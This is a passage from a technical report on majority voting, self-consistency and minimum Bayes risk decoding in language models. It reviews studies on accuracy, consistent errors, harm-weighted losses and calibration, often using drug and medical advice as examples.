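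The same formula appears in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which is often cited to show that large groups decide well. The theorem assumes that jurors err independently. Eleven samples from one model are more like eleven votes from the same juror, so they may share the same mistakes.

### Large early gains and small recent ones

In the first tests of majority voting, Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from PaLM-540B, a Google model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. On a test of commonsense questions, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Majority voting suits math because the many possible mistakes usually lead to different numbers.

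Newer models make fewer mistakes that vary from sample to sample. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting now level off after a few samples and, in some configurations, reverse at high sample counts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, five times each. Voting raised every frontier model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

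Voting can correct a large share of a model's errors even when it raises accuracy only slightly. GPT-5's first sample was right on 97.3% of the questions and the vote on 99.0%, so voting corrected 18 of roughly 28 errors and made no right answers wrong. This fits poorly with Ku's conclusion that frontier models' errors are deterministic, which better describes the ten or so errors that remained after the vote. However, GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one answer per question. The first of the five samples may have been unlucky, in which case voting gained much less than the comparison suggests.

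Small models gained more from voting, but they also lost some correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the vote corrected 98 of the first sample's wrong answers and replaced 58 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

### Hard questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond, where one would expect it to work poorly. The benchmark has 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

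| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the many losses were smaller on average than the few gains. A right answer that loses the vote usually has a probability below one half, so it has less than 50 points to lose, and on a really hard question it may have only 5. The gains can be larger because a right answer can win the vote with a probability just above 25%, which voting then raises to nearly 100%.

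The headline shares also follow almost directly from the difficulty of the test. The vote was wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Voting lowers the right answer's chance whenever that answer appears in some samples but loses the vote, so a model with a high error rate will have many such questions on any benchmark, and a stronger model would have fewer. Agreement among samples gave little warning of errors, which is the more useful finding for a deployed system. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, close to random guessing.

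Giving confident samples more weight probably wouldn't fix this. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen gave the letter it wrote over the next-best letter. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds were still at least 780 million to one. The written reasoning has probably settled the answer by then, so confidence at the last step doesn't help identify which reasoning to trust. Wang, Wei and colleagues had earlier found something similar when they weighted each vote by the whole response's length-adjusted probability. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with this weighting, against 74.4% with a plain count.

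In very small models, voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a majority vote over five samples on two math tests. It used two models with at most about a billion parameters, each in a full and a compressed version. Voting replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems and a wrong one with a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, it raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered it by 3 percentage points in the other.

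In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Requiring three votes would catch most of these cases, but the winner had fewer than three votes on 47% to 84% of all problems, and the system would need a fallback answer for each of those.

A better way of choosing among the samples cannot correct every failed vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition math questions to three open reasoning models. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, any rule that picks from those samples would have failed.

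Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes with fresh evidence. Eight more rounds of reasoning from the same model seldom changed anything. They also had the model write eight programs to compute the answer, and overruled the vote when at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Running a program gives the system information that another opinion from the same model does not, but a program can settle few questions about health or money.

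### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They asked each model every question once with greedy decoding and 15 times at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. As models got larger, they made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

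If that holds for later models, voting cannot correct a growing share of the remaining errors. The models tested date from 2024, and a temperature of 0.5 makes repeated answers more likely than a temperature of 1 would. The pattern may persist in later models, however. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across reworded versions of the question.

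Tan and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between samples identifies errors. They report the probability that samples disagree more for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen right answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, depending on the model and the test, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent errors.

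The second result is partly true by definition, since a method that relies on disagreement between answers can't detect errors on which the answers all agree. It is still a serious limit in practice. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did better, at 0.69 to 0.86, so some sign of these errors exists outside the answers.

### Voting and filtering in agents

Disagreement can still be useful if the system declines to answer when runs disagree. Mehta ran agents built on four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Each agent could search, read a document and give an answer. Each agent attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta compared a single run, a vote of three runs, and a filter that answers only when all three runs agree.

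| Model | One run | Vote of three | Filter: accuracy when it answers | Filter: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added 0.1 to 2.0 points to accuracy. The filter added 6 to 14 points for three of the models and about 1 for Gemini. With ten runs per vote, Llama's gain reached 4.4 points and GPT-5's only 0.9, while Gemini fell slightly below its single-run accuracy.

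Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action, such as a bad first search, commits the agent to a wrong path. About 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where it took at most two different paths in ten runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. This difference would explain why Llama gained most from voting.

The accuracy gains overstate the filter's benefit because the filter skips the harder questions. A fairer comparison counts all the questions. Per 100 questions, a single run of GPT-5 gives about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With the filter, it gives about 49 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and leaves 45 questions unanswered. The filter removes about two thirds of the wrong answers but also withholds 31 right ones.

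That could be a good tradeoff for a drug dose if a pharmacist can handle the unanswered questions, and a poor one for a film recommendation. For Gemini it is a poor tradeoff for any use, because the filter left about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, while declining the same number of questions at random would have left 18.

### Votes on harm

Nearly all experiments on voting count right and wrong answers, but few measure harm. The most direct of these few is *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote or collected 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. Eight models answered each question once with greedy decoding and again by majority vote, usually over 20 samples.

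| What the model received | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, greedy | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| The question and retrieved reference text | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| The question and a doctor's notes with one distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

On 200 questions, a change of 0.3 points is less than one question per model. Voting could change few answers because the samples already agreed on most questions. When the models received only the question, about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after the vote had a confidence of at least 0.8, measured by how little the samples varied.

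The doctors' notes made far more difference than majority voting. In the main experiment, with 34 models, a doctor's note without the distracting sentence cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The doctors knew the right answers when they wrote the notes, so this is an upper limit on what good reference material could achieve.

*SafeLawBench* (2025) tests whether a model picks the right answers to questions about law and safety. Voting improved the scores of 18 out of 20 models, with tiny changes for the models whose answers varied least. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model's own output is safe, so it isn't a second test of harm.

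Direct tests of voting on refusals are even harder to find, but arithmetic shows what to expect. If a model complies with a harmful request in 30% of single samples, a system that takes a vote of 11 on whether to comply will do so about 8% of the time. An attacker would then need about 13 attempts on average instead of 3. If the model complies in 70% of samples, the vote complies 92% of the time. In Larsen's data, the typical request that got any compliance got it about half of the time, and at that rate a vote is equally likely to go either way. Voting would reduce compliance with some of these requests and increase it with others, and only repeated samples of each request can show which.

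### Voting on long answers

Majority voting requires a way to tell which answers are the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers for this reason, and noted that open-ended text would need some measure of whether two responses agree. Exact matching would not work for ten pages of medical advice, because no two responses would have the same wording.

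One option is to extract a decision from each response and vote on the decisions, but the result can depend on how they are grouped. In the earlier brain bleed example, 40% of samples were for rest, 35% for a hospital and 25% for an ambulance. A vote among the three actions will usually return "rest", but a vote on whether the user needs emergency care will usually return "yes", because the hospital and ambulance samples add up to 60%. Whoever designs the vote has to see in advance that those two answers belong in the same category.

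Ranked voting makes that less necessary. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025), each sample lists several answers in order of likelihood. One of the paper's voting rules, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to the next choice on each list. If the samples that favor an ambulance put the hospital second, the hospital beats "rest" by 60 to 40.

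With eight samples per question, the best ranked-voting rule beat plain voting by an average of 3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 5.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B. However, the tests used only multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

The choice of voting rule can also change which answer wins. In one of the paper's examples, three samples rank the answers a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. Instant-runoff voting eliminates b and selects c by five votes to three. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, selects a with 17 points to 16 for c.

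Another option is to skip categories and choose the response most similar to the others. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, do this with a learned measure of similarity. They append six special tokens to each finished response and train them so that the model's internal representation of those tokens summarizes the response. Responses with the same final answer get similar summaries. The system then compares every pair of summaries and returns the response with the highest average similarity to the rest, giving extra weight to close matches.

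On short answers, the method roughly equaled ordinary voting. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the method raised the share of truthful answers compared with a single sample, from 39.9% to 43.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.0% to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Asking the model to pick the most consistent of its ten responses worked better for both models, at 44.2% and 50.6%. These gains are modest, as one would expect if many samples share the same popular misconception, and most of the smaller model's answers were still untruthful.

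Voting on one answer extracted from each response also leaves most of the text unchecked. Suppose ten responses all recommend the same painkiller, but one gives a dangerous maximum dose. The vote on the drug is unanimous, but the user sees only one response, which could be the one with the wrong dose. Voting separately on the drug, the dose and the warnings would help, but the system would then have to assemble a new answer from parts of different responses.

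Choosing the most typical response has the opposite weakness. If three responses out of ten mention that a stiff neck with a fever can mean meningitis, the typical response is one of the seven that don't. A warning can be worth including even when most samples omit it, because leaving it out could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary sentence. A vote depends only on how many samples mention the warning, so the size of that harm doesn't affect the result.

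## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding pick an answer, and does it work for advice?

A majority vote treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding lets a developer choose a *loss*, a number for how bad it is to return one answer when another is correct. The system then returns the answer with the lowest average loss. In principle the loss could reflect harm, but in nearly all experiments it measures how much two texts differ. With that kind of loss, MBR makes chatbots' answers somewhat better on average. Its effect on harmful answers is largely untested.

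### The formula and its cost

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let L(a, y) be the loss from returning a when y is correct. MBR decoding returns

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, L(a, y)$$

The formula treats the model's probability of giving an answer as the chance that the answer is correct. If the model gives an answer 30% of the time, the formula assigns that answer a 30% chance of being correct.

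No computer can sum over every possible text, so the system draws N samples and uses them twice, as the candidates and as stand-ins for the correct answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_{a \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(a, y_j)$$

Many papers replace the loss with a *utility*, which is higher for better matches. Picking the candidate with the highest average utility gives the same result.

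The system compares each sample with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten samples need 90 comparisons, 30 need 870 and 100 need 9,900. These comparisons take little compute if they only count shared words, but a lot if another language model has to make each one.

Majority voting is the special case of MBR in which the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise. An answer's average loss is then 1 minus its share of the samples, and the winner's share is the agreement rate. If six samples out of ten say "yes", three say "no" and one says "unsure", the losses are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so MBR returns "yes", as a vote would. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that MBR with this loss matches majority voting in general.

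A different loss can produce a different answer from the same samples. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the star rating of a product review. It assigns probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. A vote returns five stars. If the loss is the number of stars between the prediction and the true rating, the expected loss is 1.8 for five stars and 1.4 for three, so MBR returns three.

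When Lukasik and colleagues tested this kind of rule on Amazon reviews, the average error of their smallest PaLM-2 model fell from 0.495 stars under greedy decoding to 0.474. For the largest model, it fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. They found that gains generally shrank as models grew.

### Comparing whole texts

For written advice, the loss is usually 1 minus a similarity score. Suppose a user reports a sudden severe headache and the model gives three different answers:

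- A: Go to an emergency department now.
- B: See a doctor today, and go to an emergency department if it gets worse.
- C: Rest, and see a doctor if it gets worse.

Suppose also that the similarity is 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C.

| Candidate | Loss against A | Loss against B | Loss against C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
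| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

A vote would end in a three-way tie, but MBR picks B because it has something in common with both of the others. This makes sense if the three answers are different wordings of one idea. But if the headache comes from a brain bleed, B causes a dangerous delay, which the calculation doesn't include.

Similarity scores can also miss a reversal of meaning. "It is safe to take these together" and "It is not safe to take these together" differ by one word, and ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, scores them 0.93 out of 1. "Yes, you can combine them" gives the same advice as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so that pair scores 0. Neural similarity measures handle paraphrases better, but they can still give a high score to two answers that differ in the one detail that matters.

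### From translation to chatbots

MBR came to language models from speech recognition and translation. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a speech recognition paper, traces the history. Goel and Byrne applied MBR to speech in 2000. In 2004, Kumar and Byrne brought it to machine translation, where it beat choosing the most probable translation, especially when several near-equivalent translations had high probability. In 2020, Eikema and Aziz argued that the most probable text is a poor choice for neural models in general. A well-trained model spreads its probability over many paraphrases of the same meaning, so even the most probable text may not represent what the model usually writes.

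*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether MBR works for chatbots, where good answers to the same question can differ much more than translations of the same sentence. The researchers drew 30 answers per prompt at temperature 0.3 from each of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Prometheus-2-7B, a small language model trained to grade answers, scored each answer from 1 to 5, using each of the other answers in turn as the reference. The system returned the answer with the highest average score.

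GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and reports how often a model's answer beats GPT-4's, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. These are the average changes from greedy decoding:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 points | +0.28 |
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
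| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest of 30 answers | −3.5 | −0.04 |

In *best-of-30*, Prometheus graded each answer without a reference, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. BERTScore and embeddings use neural networks to compare texts.

With MBR, Llama 2 13B won 23.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the 22.8% that Llama 2 70B won with greedy decoding. Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the five models, still gained 3.3 points from MBR. In a separate test on two Llama 3.1 models, MBR gained 4.9 points on AlpacaEval, while asking a model to pick the most consistent of its own answers gained 2.4.

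Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why MBR beat best-of-30 with the same judge. Language models grade better when they have a reference answer, even an imperfect one, and averaging many grades reduces the effect of any single grading mistake. With a better judge, Llama 3 70B, the MT-Bench gain rose to 0.41.

MBR also works better when the samples vary. Raising the temperature improved results for Llama 2 70B up to about 1.0, above which the individual answers became too poor. Drawing more than about 20 samples brought little further benefit. MBR helped most with writing and recommendations and least with reasoning tasks such as math and coding, where fewer of the candidates are likely to be right.

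Training can give a model part of the benefit of MBR without the need to compare candidate answers each time it is used. Wu and colleagues also trained two Llama 2 models to prefer the answers that MBR ranked highest over those it ranked lowest. After three rounds of training, the 13-billion-parameter model won 15.3% of head-to-head comparisons when it used greedy decoding. Before training, it had won 8.2% with greedy decoding and 13.6% with MBR.

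These benchmarks measure which answer a judge prefers overall, so a model could gain several points by writing clearer emails while giving as much dangerous medical advice as before.

### When the safest-looking choice is a compromise

Answer B in the headache example won because it lay between the other two. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) shows the same tendency in an example about a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt tells the model to give either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Most of the sampled answers follow this instruction, but standard MBR selects the one that mixes a few steps with a line for an email, because it resembles both kinds.

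To see how common this is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of responses, each mixing several types, such as questions and statements or lists and paragraphs. They checked whether the response MBR chose from the full set was also the one it would have chosen from only the responses of the same type. The two choices matched 36% of the time with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, another neural similarity measure.

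They then tried three remedies. The *cutoff* gives almost no weight to comparisons between very different answers. *Clustering* groups the answers by type and applies MBR only within the largest group. *Structure embeddings* give more weight to comparisons between answers of similar type. The table shows how often OLMo 2 13B's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and of GPT-4o on MT-Bench, according to Prometheus:

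| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cutoff | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 13.7 points comes from the cutoff on single-turn MT-Bench, where it equals 11 of 80 questions. The cutoff did slightly worse than standard MBR on the other two tests. Clustering raised scores on all three tests, but by less than 4 points each.

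For advice, clustering has the same weakness as voting. If the largest group of samples tells the user to rest, MBR only chooses the best way to say so. A compromise can also be the better answer when the samples disagree about the facts, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a reply naming both possibilities may be appropriate. For example, a user with an ambiguous symptom may be better served by hearing about both possibilities than by a confident account of one.

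### Building an answer that no sample contained

Standard MBR can only return one of its samples. Tomov and colleagues remove this limit for answers that a program can convert into a simpler structure, such as a list. Suppose three samples list the warning signs that mean someone with a headache should go to hospital. One lists a stiff neck and fever, another fever and confusion, and the third confusion and a stiff neck. If the loss counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted items equally, the best list contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. Each sign here appears in two of the three samples, so the best list includes all three signs, although no single sample did.

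The best list can also be empty. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a model asked which oceans border the United States. If one sample says the Pacific, another the Atlantic and a third the Indian Ocean, no ocean appears in at least half of the samples, so the method returns an empty list. This works as abstention, although two of the three discarded answers were right.

The experiments used 20 samples per question from four Gemma and Qwen models. On questions with several right answers, the average number of wrong or missing items fell from 0.93 with greedy decoding to 0.73 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and from 0.62 to 0.53 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The improvement was greatest when the samples disagreed most. On trivia questions with one right answer, where the method is the same as voting, the larger model's error rate barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.4%.

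A list of items still has to be turned into readable advice, and Tomov and colleagues note that this may not be feasible for every task. They recommend the method mainly where the structured answer is more useful than the text.

### Bringing in other information

A consistent error survives any way of comparing or combining one model's samples. Two versions of MBR draw on something else as well.

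Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, average over several versions of a model, because slightly different weights can fit the training data about equally well. Other versions may not repeat an error that one version always makes, and MBR can then treat that error like any other disagreement. With four versions of Gemma 2B and no extra comparisons, scores on an English-to-German translation test rose from 19.9 to about 21 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Pooling samples from three different models gave larger gains on another translation test.

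The evidence on false statements is less clear. Daheim and colleagues scored news summaries with FactCC, which measures whether a summary is consistent with its article. A single conventionally trained model scored 27.5. The four ways of combining model versions scored 26.1, 27.4, 27.5 and 32.9, so only one clearly did better. All four beat a single model trained with the paper's own method, which scored 23.6, but a developer choosing between systems would care more about the comparison with the conventional model.

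The same calculation produces a confidence signal. If even the best candidate has a high expected loss, the system can abstain. On a translation test, this signal helped identify the inputs the models handled badly. Daheim and colleagues say their methods can't guarantee that no output will be harmful.

*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) weights each sample using a *reward model*, a separate network that scores how good an answer is. The weight is proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the sample's reward score and β sets how strongly that score matters. With β = 0.1, the value used most in the paper, a sample scoring 0.9 counts about 7.4 times as much as one scoring 0.7. One right answer with a high score can therefore outweigh four wrong answers that agree with each other.

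On competition math, this method usually matched or beat the better of best-of-N and reward-weighted voting. With the strongest pairing of model and reward model, a version that adjusts the number of samples to the difficulty of the problem needed only one sample for all but the hardest 15% of problems. On coding tasks, the reward model, which had been trained on math, gave such low scores that the system requested far too many samples. A reward model for medical advice would have to be good at medicine, and much of the safety would then come from the reward model rather than from MBR.

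### Bias from the metric or judge

MBR picks the answer that scores best on its metric, so it tends to favor answers that the metric overrates. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports this bias in every version of MBR it examined, in both summarization and translation. Drawing more samples generally improves quality but makes the bias worse, because a set of 100 candidates is more likely than a set of 10 to include one that scores well through a quirk of the metric.

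In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 reports per chest X-ray image from 13 versions of report-writing models and chose the report most similar to the rest. They compared similarity measures on the same samples. One measure, CheXbert, checks which of 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung, two reports share. Another, RadGraph, compares the medical terms and the relations between them.

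On MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital X-rays, choosing reports by RadGraph instead of CheXbert raised the RadGraph score for all 13 models but also lowered the accuracy of the 14 findings for all of them, by an average of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that used RadGraph both to choose reports and to evaluate them would have seen only the improvement.

Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting answers with Prometheus and evaluating them with GPT-4o. But two language models can still share biases, and Eikema and colleagues warn that such judges may score longer or more elaborate responses higher. Length alone doesn't explain Wu and colleagues' gains, since picking the longest answer made AlpacaEval results worse. A shared bias toward confident, complete-sounding advice would be harder to detect, and it could cause harm when the advice should have been tentative.

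### Weighing answers by harm

A loss based on harm compares an answer with the facts instead of with another text. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the model answers "safe" in 60% of samples and "dangerous" in 40%. Wrongly answering "safe" has a loss of 100, and "check with a pharmacist first" has a loss of 2 whether or not the combination is safe, because of the delay and inconvenience.

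| Answer | Loss if safe (60%) | Loss if dangerous (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| "Check with a pharmacist first" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A majority vote returns "safe", with an expected loss of 40. Harm-weighted MBR returns "check first", with an expected loss of 2. If p is the chance of danger, saying "safe" has an expected loss of 100p, so checking is better whenever p is above 2%. In general, the threshold is the loss from checking divided by the loss from a wrong "safe". If a wrong "safe" had a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.2%.

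The developer has to add "check first" to the candidates, because it may not appear in any sample, and can add other answers the same way. If "don't combine them" has a loss of 10 when the combination is safe and 0 when it is dangerous, it becomes the best answer once the chance of danger exceeds 80%.

The same arithmetic can preserve a warning that most samples leave out, such as the meningitis warning that appeared in only three of ten responses. If leaving out a needed warning is 50 times as bad as including an unnecessary one, the warning belongs in the answer whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. With such a low threshold, however, the answer may fill up with warnings, some of which may contradict each other.

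With few samples, a 2% threshold requires all of them to agree. If one sample out of ten dissents, the estimated chance of danger is already 10%, so the system answers "safe" only if all ten samples do. This rule is close to Mehta's filter, which answered only when all three runs agreed. The rule can still miss rare dissent. If 3% of samples call the combination dangerous, a set of ten will contain no such answer 74% of the time, and a set of a hundred will contain none 5% of the time.

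### When the samples misstate the risk

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of p. If the combination is dangerous but every sampled answer is "safe", the estimated loss of answering "safe" is 0, while the real loss is 100. Making the loss a thousand times larger wouldn't change the answer, because it would still be multiplied by an estimated probability of zero. Harm-weighted MBR can therefore act on warnings that appear in a minority of samples, but it can't add a warning when no sample contains one.

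Lowering the temperature can make that minority too small to change the answer. Suppose 5% of one-word answers at temperature 1 are "dangerous". Saying "safe" then has an expected loss of 5, so the system tells the user to check. At temperature 0.5, the share of "dangerous" answers falls to about 0.3%, the expected loss of "safe" falls to 0.3, and the system says "safe", even though neither the drugs nor the model has changed. A developer who lowers the temperature for serious questions and also weighs answers by harm could end up with a less cautious system than harm weighting alone would produce.

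False alarms make a system tiresome. If 5% of the model's samples report a false danger for every harmless pair of drugs, the rule will often send people to a pharmacist unnecessarily. A thousand of these referrals add up to a total loss of 2,000, the same as 20 wrong "safe" answers. The rule is of little use unless the model is calibrated, meaning that its sample frequencies track the chance of being right.

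In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) tested a closely related method on tutoring and peer review. The method estimates the probability of each possible state, such as the right teaching strategy or the right review score, and chooses the text with the highest expected utility across those states. They found that this can improve the responses, but they also ran into bad probability estimates. When they asked Qwen3-14B for review scores without examples, it put almost all its probability on one score, even though human reviewers often disagree.

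Daheim and Gurevych tried a rule that considers only a set of plausible states and picks the answer with the highest worst-case utility. It could make results worse by favoring generic text, and averaging over the states tended to do better. In the drug example, a worst-case rule would choose "check first" whenever the plausible set included danger, however small its probability. If the set left out a 4% chance of danger as too unlikely, the rule would choose "safe", even though the expected loss would be 4 for "safe" and 2 for "check first".

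### Tests on medical and harmful answers

The closest medical evidence comes from another part of Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They counted how many of the 32 reports mentioned each finding and included the findings whose count reached a threshold, instead of choosing a whole report. They compared a simple majority with a threshold tuned to do well on average across the 14 findings, with rare findings counting as much as common ones.

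On MIMIC-CXR, the tuned threshold raised the average score per finding by 0.064 and left the pooled score for all findings almost unchanged. On a smaller dataset, IU-Xray, it raised the average per finding by 0.055 but lowered the pooled score by 0.142. Changing what counts as a good answer therefore changed which findings the system reported, even though the model and its samples stayed the same. Neither score reflects how serious it is to miss a given finding, so the results don't show whether patients would have been safer.

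Zhao and colleagues also turned lists of findings back into written reports. Improvements in the lists sometimes shrank, grew or reversed in the reports. Rewriting could remove a false finding and lose a correct one in the same report. A harm-weighted system for advice could fail in the same way, by correctly selecting a warning and then producing text that omits it or makes it vague.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether MBR makes harmful advice rarer, or how it changes the variance in harmful answers. The closest tests cover preferences between chatbot answers, the accuracy of summaries, and findings on X-rays. The AlpacaEval gains aren't evidence of safety, though MBR may still make harmful advice rarer.

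In a test on models A and B, introduced at the start, MBR would probably do what voting does. It should fix A if A's harmless answers resemble each other, and leave B unchanged. Harm weighting could help B only if some of its samples hinted at the danger.

To measure this on real questions, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times per question and have a different judge from the one that selected the answers grade the harm. With Wu and colleagues' settings, ten repetitions would take 8,700 comparisons per question, or 1.74 million for 200 questions. A similarity score that needs less computation would make the test practical, but it would also be more likely to confuse "safe" with "not safe".

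## What happens to calibration when many samples become one answer?

Majority voting and MBR decoding draw many answers and show the user one. The more the answers disagree, the more likely the chosen one is to be wrong, so a system can use the disagreement to warn the user or decline to answer. How well this works depends on the model, the temperature and the kind of question, and it doesn't work for errors that the model makes every time.

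### Three kinds of confidence

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. For a one-word answer such as "safe", a developer can read it from the softmax. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "True". The *agreement rate* is the share of samples that give the same answer, so if seven out of ten say "safe", it is 70%. *Stated confidence* is the confidence expressed in the text of the answer, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "probably".

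Token probability, stated confidence and agreement rate can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose a model reasons before answering, and seven of ten responses conclude "safe" and three "dangerous". Only the agreement rate, at 70%, reflects the split. The token probability of the last word may still be 99% in all ten responses, as Bahuguna's results suggest, and all ten may also include the phrase "90% sure".

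Each decoding rule affects the three differently:

| Decoding rule | Token probability | Agreement rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Rises for the likeliest token, if measured after dividing the scores by T | Rises | May hardly change |
| Greedy decoding | 100% for every chosen token, measured the same way | About 100% on every question | Comes from the single answer |
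| Majority voting | Plays no part in a plain count | Equals the winner's share of the votes | Comes from whichever response the system shows |
| MBR decoding | Plays no part once the samples exist | Gives way to the average loss against the other samples | Comes from the chosen response |

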